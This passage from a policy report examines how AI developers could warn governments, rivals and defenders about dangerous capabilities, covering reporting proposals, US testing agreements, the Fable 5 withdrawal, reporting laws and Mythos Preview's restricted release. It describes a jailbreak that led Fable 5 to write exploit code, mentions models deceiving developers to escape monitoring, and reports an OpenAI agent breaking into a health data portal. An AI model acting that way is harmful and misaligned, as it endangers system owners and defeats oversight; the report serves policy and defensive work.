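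In the same year, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a design without a central coordinator. Developers would report directly to governments, other developers and independent experts, and the kind of information would determine who received it. Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors also worked, so the proposal partly reflects what people at a developer thought developers might accept.

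| Information | Government | Other developers and independent experts |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment: architecture, training data, computing power, planned training runs, expected uses | Yes | No |
| Risks and harms: safety tests, dangerous capabilities, accidents and near-misses | Yes | Yes |
| Mitigations: safeguards, monitoring, security, customer screening | Yes | Yes |

Appendices on cybersecurity and biosecurity give examples. In cybersecurity, only governments would learn where a model's data centres are, which known flaws remain in the software used to build it, and whether the developer intends it to be used in attacks. All three groups would receive evidence that the model can find and exploit flaws, write malware, trick people into giving away passwords, or copy itself. They would also receive full reports of any theft of the model.

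In biology, only governments would learn which papers and data the model was trained on, who its intended users were, and how well it performed at general biological science. Kolt and colleagues count laboratory procedures and tacit knowledge (skills people learn by doing) as part of general biological science. But all three groups would receive the results of tests for biological risk, such as whether a model can help someone make a controlled pathogen.

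The virus finding falls under both headings, so it should go only to the government as a test of tacit knowledge but to everyone as a test of biological risk. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap and don't offer a precise boundary. One solution would be to tell rivals and outside experts that the model raised novices' success at a difficult laboratory task from 15% to 60%, but tell only the government which task it was.

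Kolt and colleagues would also give the government some information that O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep out of reports, including a model's architecture and training methods. They argue that officials need this information to judge the risks for themselves. That's a good reason for a regulator to have it, but an official preparing hospitals for an outbreak doesn't need it, so a warning can leave it out and be safer to send.

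Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to join. But this rule could leave out the developer who most needs the warning. If the rival in the example had not joined, it might publish its model without knowing what to test for. DNA companies are not among the three groups of recipients, so they would depend on a government to tell them.

Kolt and colleagues expected companies to worry about their reputations and suggested removing the developer's name from reports to rivals and experts. They conceded that the tests might still reveal who had run them. This seems likely because there are only a handful of leading developers. They also proposed that developers pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually if they took part in good faith. A legal duty to report would be stronger, but they warned that having to disclose safety tests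 could discourage some companies from testing thoroughly.

They left the timing open. A report could be due a set number of days before release, or when a model crossed a threshold, and governments might hear sooner than everyone else. If the deadline were 30 days before release, a developer that used the model internally for six months first would not have to tell anyone about the virus finding until the fifth month.

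### A fusion center for classified threats

In both 2024 designs, most information flows from companies to the government. Rebecca Hersman, a GovAI researcher and former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argued in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) that the government also has information that companies need. She proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center where the two sides would combine what they know.

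The virus finding shows why this might help. The developer knows that its model teaches novices a difficult step, but it doesn't know whether that step has ever stopped anyone from making a weapon. Intelligence agencies might know, so the two would need to combine their knowledge to judge how urgent the finding is. It would be an emergency if people trying to build weapons had repeatedly failed at that step, and less urgent if they had always failed much earlier.

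Companies would send the center their capability findings, dangerous prompts and outputs, signs of suspicious users, and evidence that foreign actors were targeting them. They would not send identifiable user logs or proprietary information. Staff with security clearances would compare this material with intelligence, test models on classified computers, and judge whether particular information was too dangerous to release. They could also write less sensitive versions of their conclusions for people without clearances.

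The center would need the companies' trust, which was low when Hersman wrote. On 12 June 2026, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, and Anthropic restored access to them on 30 June after reaching an agreement. Hersman compared the episode to a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went. She therefore wanted firewalls to stop officials from using information to punish the companies that had shared it with the center, and legal protection for companies that shared in good faith. The center would not collect foreign intelligence or enforce the law.

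Export controls are another obstacle because they restrict sharing information that could help someone make a weapon. A company that passes on a controlled finding may face civil or criminal penalties, so its lawyers might reasonably advise it to say nothing. Hersman thought that a formal center could clarify who may receive such findings, but that Congress might also have to change the law.

She wanted the center to begin with biology, where she claimed government and industry had no established channels for sharing information. Companies have long exchanged information about cyberattacks, which are common, through organisations set up for the purpose. Biological attacks are rare, and much of what the government knows about them is highly classified.

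The claim is too strong if taken literally. Hersman herself notes that CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum can pass on concerns about AI through voluntary sharing, and Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to tell government institutes and the Forum about worrying biological capabilities. The United States also has an advisory board that assesses whether publishing particular life sciences research would be dangerous. But none of these gives a developer classified intelligence in return, or provides an established route from an AI company to the laboratories and DNA firms that might have to respond. The narrower claim that biology lacks this kind of two-way channel is much more plausible, but it rests mainly on Hersman's experience, since she does not survey the existing arrangements.

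### Who would learn of the virus finding

None of the proposals sets a firm timetable, so the table gives the order in which people would learn of the finding, where a proposal indicates one.

| Recipient | O’Brien and colleagues | Kolt and colleagues | Hersman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | The coordinator hears first and gets the full test results. The biology group hears after the coordinator has assessed them. | Chosen agencies get the full results and details of training, at a date still to be decided. | Cleared staff hear first, through routine sharing, and compare the finding with intelligence. |
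| Rival developers | Those in the working group hear with the agencies. Others hear if the group decides to tell them. | Those that contribute reports get the risk results, perhaps without the developer's name. | Cleared employees may hear after the analysis. Others get a less sensitive version, if any. |
| Independent biologists | Those in the working group hear with the agencies. | Chosen experts get the same results as rivals. | Those with clearance or special permission may hear. |
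| DNA companies | They hear when the group needs their help. | They have no direct channel. | They may get a less sensitive version after the analysis. |
| The public | People hear after defenders have had time to respond. | The proposal sets no date. | The proposal sets no date. |

O'Brien and colleagues' proposal would give DNA companies the best chance of hearing a warning in time to act. Kolt and colleagues' proposal would be better at reaching rivals, provided they have joined. Hersman's center would give the government the best understanding of the threat, but it might be slow to tell anyone else.

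### How a warning could still fail

O'Brien and colleagues expected their coordinator to receive between 100 and 1,000 reports a year. Fifteen people working 220 days each would have 33 working days per report if there were 100, and about three if there were 1,000. Most reports would come from five to ten companies testing their models every quarter. If ten companies reported on all six kinds of danger each quarter, there would be 240 reports a year, which seems manageable. Monthly reporting would produce 720, not counting any from the public. The coordinator could handle reports from known evaluators first, but a stranger with an important finding would then have to wait.

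Without a coordinator, the number of messages grows faster as developers join. If ten developers each have one report to share, they send ten messages through a clearinghouse but 90 if they send the reports to one another, and each developer then has nine to sort through. The fusion center might struggle most with volume, because suspicious prompts are far more common than new capabilities and few people would have the clearances to read them.

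Sharing with more organisations also makes leaks more likely. Suppose that each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a finding within a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 18% with ten recipients and 45% with 30. A coordinator can keep the list short, but it holds everyone's secrets, which makes it an attractive target for spies. Kolt and colleagues would let a developer tell some agencies and not others, which would help with a finding as sensitive as this one. Hersman's center would probably be the most secure, but it would require clearances, which are slow to obtain and limited to US citizens, while many AI researchers are foreign. A cleared executive might also be unable to share the warning with the engineers who had to retrain the model, as with a TLP:RED warning.

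A warning may also reach people who have no power to act on it. O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator could pass on a report but not stop a release, and in their virus scenario officials *ask* the developer to restrict access. Kolt and colleagues listed legal authority among the qualities a government recipient should have, yet one of their main candidates was the AI Safety Institute, which was not a regulator. Hersman deliberately gave the center no power to punish. Companies will probably tell more to a body that can't penalise them, so there is a good case for separating enforcement from receiving warnings. But someone else in government then needs the authority to intervene and a way of learning when to use it. None of these designs would itself give the recipients a new power to stop the developer in the example from releasing its model anyway.

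Finally, there may be no defence to prepare, for example if the virus has no vaccine or treatment and anyone who learns the step can use it. Telling hospitals and DNA companies would achieve little and would increase the risk of a leak. Those who control the models most need to know, since they can secure the weights, pause development or remove the capability. O'Brien and colleagues recognise that officials may have to limit who can develop such a capability when defences are impossible. Kolt and colleagues' proposal would send the warning to the right companies, except for those outside the scheme. In this case, a coordinator should be able to skip most of the usual recipients, and Hersman's proposal to assess the danger of the information itself would help it decide which ones.

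### What the government has built

The closest thing to a federal coordinator is a clearinghouse that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026. He told the Treasury to form it by 2 July with CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse is meant to identify vulnerabilities and distribute patches, according to Venable's *New EO on AI, Innovation, and Security* (2026), a law firm's summary of the order. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* similarly states a policy of modernising information systems and hardening them against external threats. The clearinghouse therefore deals with software flaws and would have no obvious place for the virus finding, whereas O'Brien and colleagues wanted one for reports about what models can do.

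A week after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still discussed the clearinghouse as a plan. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget, and companies' cooperation with the order is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service also warned that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. O'Brien and colleagues' design has the same weakness. A clearinghouse for software flaws would also be much busier than one for capabilities. If 15 people had one year to handle the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic alone had reported by November 2026, they would have about two-thirds of a working day for each.

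Parts of the other designs already exist voluntarily. CAISI tests some models before release, and members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information, so two of Kolt and colleagues' three groups of recipients already have a channel. The fusion center was still a proposal when Hersman published it in July. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president had told security agencies to work with industry on protecting data centers and AI systems, possibly by sharing information, but had not ordered such a center.

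The Congressional Research Service's list of tasks in the June order includes none on biology. Under these arrangements, a developer that found the virus result would probably take it to CAISI and rely on the staff there to find the right people in the health and defence departments.

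## Telling governments before release

A government can find out what an unreleased model can do in several ways. The developer can brief officials, as Anthropic did before it released Mythos Preview, or give government scientists the model to test themselves. A law can require the developer to report its findings. Officials can also hear from someone other than the developer. In June 2026, a report by Amazon researchers led the US government to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two models it had released three days earlier.

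A briefing is usually the quickest way to tell a government, but officials who get only a briefing have to trust the developer's tests and its choice of what to mention. The developer also has to know whom to call. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked that spring with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies. A smaller developer might not have a contact in any of them.

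### Testing agreements in the United States

CAISI is supposed to solve that problem, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made it the industry's main point of contact for testing. It has agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

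Under these agreements, CAISI can examine a model before and after its public release. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model that has learned to refuse hacking requests might otherwise score close to zero on a hacking test even if it could do all the tasks. Testing it without the refusals shows what someone could do with the model after stealing it or getting around its safeguards.

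CAISI can also test models on classified systems, and experts from other agencies can take part. These experts give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. If the virus finding described earlier reached CAISI, it could share the finding with biological weapons experts through the taskforce. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that had not yet been released.

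An agreement of this kind fixes one weakness of a briefing, since government testers may find a capability that the developer missed or preferred not to mention. But it depends on the developer handing over the model early enough. NIST did not say in its announcement how early that must be, which models the agreements cover, or what CAISI should do with an alarming result. Outsiders also have trouble checking the agreements. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported for Reuters in *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* that details of the May agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

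By November, the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. The head of NIST was filling in as director, after one director had lasted only days in April and his replacement had resigned after a few months. The center had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

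Two former officials told the news agency that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear political appointees could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

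Both could be true, and both would matter to a developer with a warning to give. A center that the president listens to can get hospitals and power companies to act sooner. But CAISI appealed to developers partly because it was removed from enforcement, since NIST is not a regulator. That distance was never great, because NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls. In June the department used those controls against a developer that had been cooperating with CAISI.

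### Thirty days for the government

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which also created the clearinghouse for software flaws, set up another route for the models that are best at hacking. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

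In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. In the text published by the White House, the framework lets a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies
- give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

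The 30-day period in the middle item ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does, although news reports often describe the period as a review before release. Suppose a developer gives a model to the government on 1 March, to banks and power companies on 31 March, and to everyone on 31 May. The government would have three months to prepare for the public release and the banks would have two. If everyone else got the model on 31 March, the government would have 30 days and the banks none.

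The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still be within the framework. An earlier draft, from May, had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Thirty days is probably long enough to run a set of hacking tests and brief the agencies most at risk, but it is much too short to patch thousands of flaws, as the backlog of Anthropic's open-source reports shows.

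The order promises developers confidentiality, protection against untrustworthy insiders, and limits on how the government may use what it receives. It covers only cyber capabilities, so the virus finding would not qualify. It also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. So on 2 June a developer could reasonably have concluded that the government might ask to see its models but would not block their release.

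### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected defenders.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter directing it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive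 the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The administration cited national security. It feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards, typically with an unusual prompt. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no details, and the government had described its evidence to the company only verbally.

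The evidence turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 in a way that made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic did not deny that the method worked, but argued that the result was harmless because other models could do the same without special prompting. It tested eight other models, and all of them reproduced the exploit. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese competitor.

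Anthropic also distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class. It said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It thought no company could prevent every narrow one. It said a rule requiring a model's recall over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

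The government's position has some merit. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and only the safeguards stop a Fable user from doing the same. An official who learned on a Friday that somebody had got past those safeguards could not know whether a worse method would follow. But that uncertainty would justify urgent questions to Anthropic more easily than an immediate ban on every foreign user. The order looks disproportionate on the public technical evidence, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its product restored. This includes the report that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

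On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. In the meantime, the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

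Part of the trouble was that the two sides had no common scale for how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could discover it.

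If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon method would score very low on the first criterion. That result is convenient for the company that proposed the scale. But O'Brien and colleagues had wanted agreed severity labels for capability reports for the same reason, and a scale drafted by several companies would be better than a phone call.

### How much to tell the state

Developers might conclude that they should tell the government less. Anthropic had let officials test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but that did not protect it. A developer might fear that any weakness it reports will become a reason to shut it down.

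But silence would not have protected Anthropic either, because the information came from Amazon's researchers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance officials will hear about a weakness from someone else after release, and that they then order a recall half of the time. A developer that keeps quiet has a 30% chance of a recall. If a halted launch hurt the company as much as a recall, telling officials first would be better as long as the chance of them halting the launch was below 30%. A halted launch usually does less harm, since no customers lose a service they rely on. If it did half as much harm, telling officials would be better as long as that chance was below 60%.

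A developer has less reason to report a finding that nobody else is likely to make. If the chance of someone else discovering it were 5%, staying silent would carry only a 2.5% chance of a recall, and a company thinking only of itself would say nothing. Fear of punishment does the most damage in these cases, because the developer's warning is most valuable when defenders have no other way of hearing about the finding.

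Anthropic responded by promising to give designated officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, show it reports on malicious users before publishing them, join the new clearinghouse, and assign staff to work alongside government testers.

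This is weak evidence that openness benefits developers, because Anthropic was under unusual pressure. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. The Defense Department had already labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Politico had reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Any warning about a dangerous capability would therefore go to a government that was in dispute with the company over other matters. Hersman's proposed firewalls were meant to solve this problem.

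The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to define that power in a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The framework that the White House did not publish

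The agencies' 60 days ran out on 1 August. On 4 August, the White House met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss the framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune's *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that the framework was finished by then. The White House said it had no plans to release the details, but people who spoke to Politico said the assessments would cover only the most advanced American models and exempt cheaper ones.

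Reed Albergotti defended the secrecy in a Semafor column. He argued that there was little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. He thought the framework's real purpose was to give the government early knowledge of what was coming. That could help it with both attack and defence in cyberspace, and a government would want to keep that advantage private anyway. He compared today's AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of science and regulation to become safe.

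Albergotti was answering AI safety advocates who had criticised the secrecy. He granted that drug approvals and car safety tests are not secret for a reason, and that keeping the whole process secret does not inspire confidence in the government's ability to evaluate the models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected more broadly in November. He told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter to be settled in secret at the executive's discretion, and that this pushed aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He thought such consequential decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". Senate Democrats had complained in August that the administration's approach was "unpredictable".

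Albergotti is right that the tests should stay secret. If the government published its hacking tasks, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry officials. Results on unreleased models should also stay secret, for the same reasons as any capability warning. But his comparison to aviation is awkward, because aviation became safe partly because investigators published the causes of crashes so that every airline could learn from them.

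His argument about a head start also has a weakness. The NSA, whose director decides which models the framework covers, breaks into networks as well as defending them, so it may be slow to tell software makers about the flaws a model finds. A published rule for handling those flaws would reassure developers and foreign customers without revealing the flaws themselves.

Much of the rest could be public too. The June order already disclosed the 30-day limit and who makes the decision, apparently without harm. The White House could also say how long the government takes to reply, what a developer can do if it disagrees, who sees the results, and whether officials may use those results to restrict a release. A developer needs this information to estimate how likely a report is to stop its launch. The companies at the meeting may have learned the answers in private, but other developers, hospitals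 and foreign governments would have to guess.

### Britain's place in the queue

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal right to access models and tests them with the companies' consent, but it has had good access. Besides testing Fable's safeguards, it examined GPT-6 Astra before release, as its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, a Reuters report. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A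 British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. All of these sources were unnamed, but officials of two governments with different interests agreed on the main fact.

The American official said that the White House wanted to secure US systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". Britain's early access to Astra could fit that policy if the Americans had gone first. The institute did not get Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to certain US organisations, which suggests that it was following the request, though it may also have been following the limits the government had set on Mythos 5 in June. De Zoete wrote that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps",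 which leaves open the possibility that it would miss some.

Going second leaves British testers less time. If the Americans took their full 30 days and the public got the model a week later, the British would have one week. British hospitals and banks also use much of the same software as American ones, so they need a warning about as early. The best argument for the American policy is that every extra recipient can leak. But the institute was already an experienced recipient, and if one more recipient added a 2% chance of a leak, as in the earlier example, that would be a small risk to take for a second opinion from a better-funded laboratory.

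Allies may also be among the first victims. The day before Politico's report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give the institute early access. Neither the White House nor the companies had immediately commented when Reuters asked, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal removes an obstacle but does not oblige developers to share their models. A testing programme that depends on voluntary access can lose and regain it within days, and Britain had no legal means of influencing either decision.

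### What the law requires

Legal duties should be more stable. The main ones, and one proposed in Congress, cover different events and have very different deadlines.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, internal use | The developer assesses catastrophic risk from using its own models internally | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | California Office of Emergency Services | Confidential channel; exempt from the state's public records law | In force since January 2026 |
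| California SB 53, incidents | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from the public records law; the state may pass reports to other authorities | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, notification | A general-purpose model has, or will have, high-impact capabilities | Two weeks | European Commission | Officials must protect trade secrets, but the Commission publishes a list of such models | In force since August 2025 |
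| EU AI Act, incidents | A serious incident involving such a model | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets | In force since August 2025 |
| S. 4656, security incidents | Theft of a model, foreign infiltration, or tampering | 72 hours | Defense Department | The department must write rules to protect reports | Bill; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless enacted |
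| S. 4656, model behaviour | A serious weakness, or a concerning capability not yet disclosed to the department | Seven days | Defense Department | As above | As above |

SB 53's duty on internal use is unusual because it applies to models that nobody outside the company can use. The duty covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The state receives a summary of the company's assessment, not the test results. A dangerous result from the start of a quarter could go unreported for nearly three months, by which time the developer may have released the model.

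The incident rule is faster but applies only after something has gone wrong. It covers injuries or deaths after a model's weights are stolen or its developer loses control of it, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless the developer was testing for that behaviour. The Hugging Face breach apparently injured nobody, so it would count only if it fit this last category.

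In Europe, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers plan such training in advance, so they can give the Commission the required notice before the model is finished. Most of the leading developers have also signed a code of practice, though Meta refused. Signatories give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they put it on the European market. The code also gives them two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm.

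No rule in force would guarantee an early warning about the virus finding. California's summaries of internal use would not cover it, because the danger comes from members of the public using the model. It is also not an incident, because nobody has been harmed. SB 53 does require large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model, with redactions for public safety. EU regulators could get the result in the signatory's report at about the same time. Both documents would probably come too late for DNA companies to prepare.

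A U.S. Senate bill, S. 4656, would do better. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June, the day of the president's order, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. Under the bill, the Defense Department's contracts with companies that supply leading AI models would have to require those companies to report any "materially concerning model behavior", including increased ability to carry out cyberattacks, capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons, deception, and automated research towards more powerful AI. The requirement would apply to any model the contractor develops or trains, so it appears to cover unreleased ones.

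The developer in the example would have seven days to report a dangerous capability to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The department would pass the report to the NSA's AI security centre, Cyber Command and several of its own offices, and notify the armed services committees within another seven days. Congress could therefore hear about the capability two weeks after the developer found it. Health officials would hear only if the Secretary of Defense chose to tell them.

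The bill also has gaps. A developer with no defence contract would not have to report anything, and the department's dispute with Anthropic shows that a leading company can fall out with it. The seven days begin when the contractor discovers behaviour that the department's guidance specifies or that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material". Companies could argue about whether borderline results qualify, although the department would have to publish examples. The bill leaves the details of confidentiality to the department and sets no deadline for reporting other incidents that the secretary decides need timely notice.

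The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would apply more widely, but its trigger, deadline, recipient and confidentiality rules could all change before a vote. In December, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to Politico reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would require more reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would override state laws only if they were weaker, so California's stricter rules could survive.

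The administration has moved somewhat in the same direction. In September, Trump asked the leading companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement. On 9 October, his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times' account gives no deadline, penalty or legal basis for that demand. The demand covers incidents, so developers would not have to report a worrying test result.

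Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, though in a more favourable Congress, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has published a plan that goes further than either bill's reporting duties. The plan calls for mandatory incident reports and a government power to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. If one agency received the reports and could also halt deployment, developers would have the same reason as under the June order to keep quiet about uncertain findings.

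## Restricted release to defenders before the public

A restricted release gives a model to selected users, usually defenders, and withholds it from everyone else. It also warns those users about what the model can do. A software maker that is only told about a new hacking ability has to take the developer's word for it and still doesn't know where its own flaws are. If it also gets the model, it can use it to find flaws in its own code and start fixing them before attackers have an equivalent tool.

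Releasing a model to defenders first works only if the dangerous capability is also useful for defence. The method would not suit the virus finding, because hospitals and DNA companies gain little from a model that teaches laboratory technique. Hacking is a much better fit, and all three main cases from 2026 concern it.

### What Anthropic found in Mythos Preview

In the weeks before the announcement of 7 April 2026, a small team at Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source software for unknown flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The team put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph, asking it to find a security flaw. Each copy of the model worked on a different file, and the team began with the files that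 the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. Another copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. Mythos Preview improved most at exploiting flaws. It turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit by morning.

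Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic would not describe the rest. For some findings it published a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that is computed from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written the document by April. The company promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

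### Who heard about the model, and when

When it announced the model, Anthropic wrote that many partners had already been using it for several weeks. If, as the company says, it briefed senior US officials before any outside release, those officials heard about the model in March at the latest. A company official said the briefings included CISA and NIST, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026).

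About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relies on a CNBC report. CNBC's two anonymous sources said the call covered AI security and how to respond if models came to favour attackers. Anthropic's rivals may therefore have heard about Mythos on the call, but the reports don't establish that they did.

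Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of major banks to a short-notice meeting at the Treasury on 7 April, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Officials wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. Those called included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Regulators consider all the banks called to the meeting important to the stability of the financial system. Three days later, the Bank of Canada met Canada's major lenders, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting.

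Banks that did not already have the model received this private warning no earlier than the public one. JPMorgan was the only bank among the launch partners. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley also had access, and the government had asked them to use it to look for flaws.

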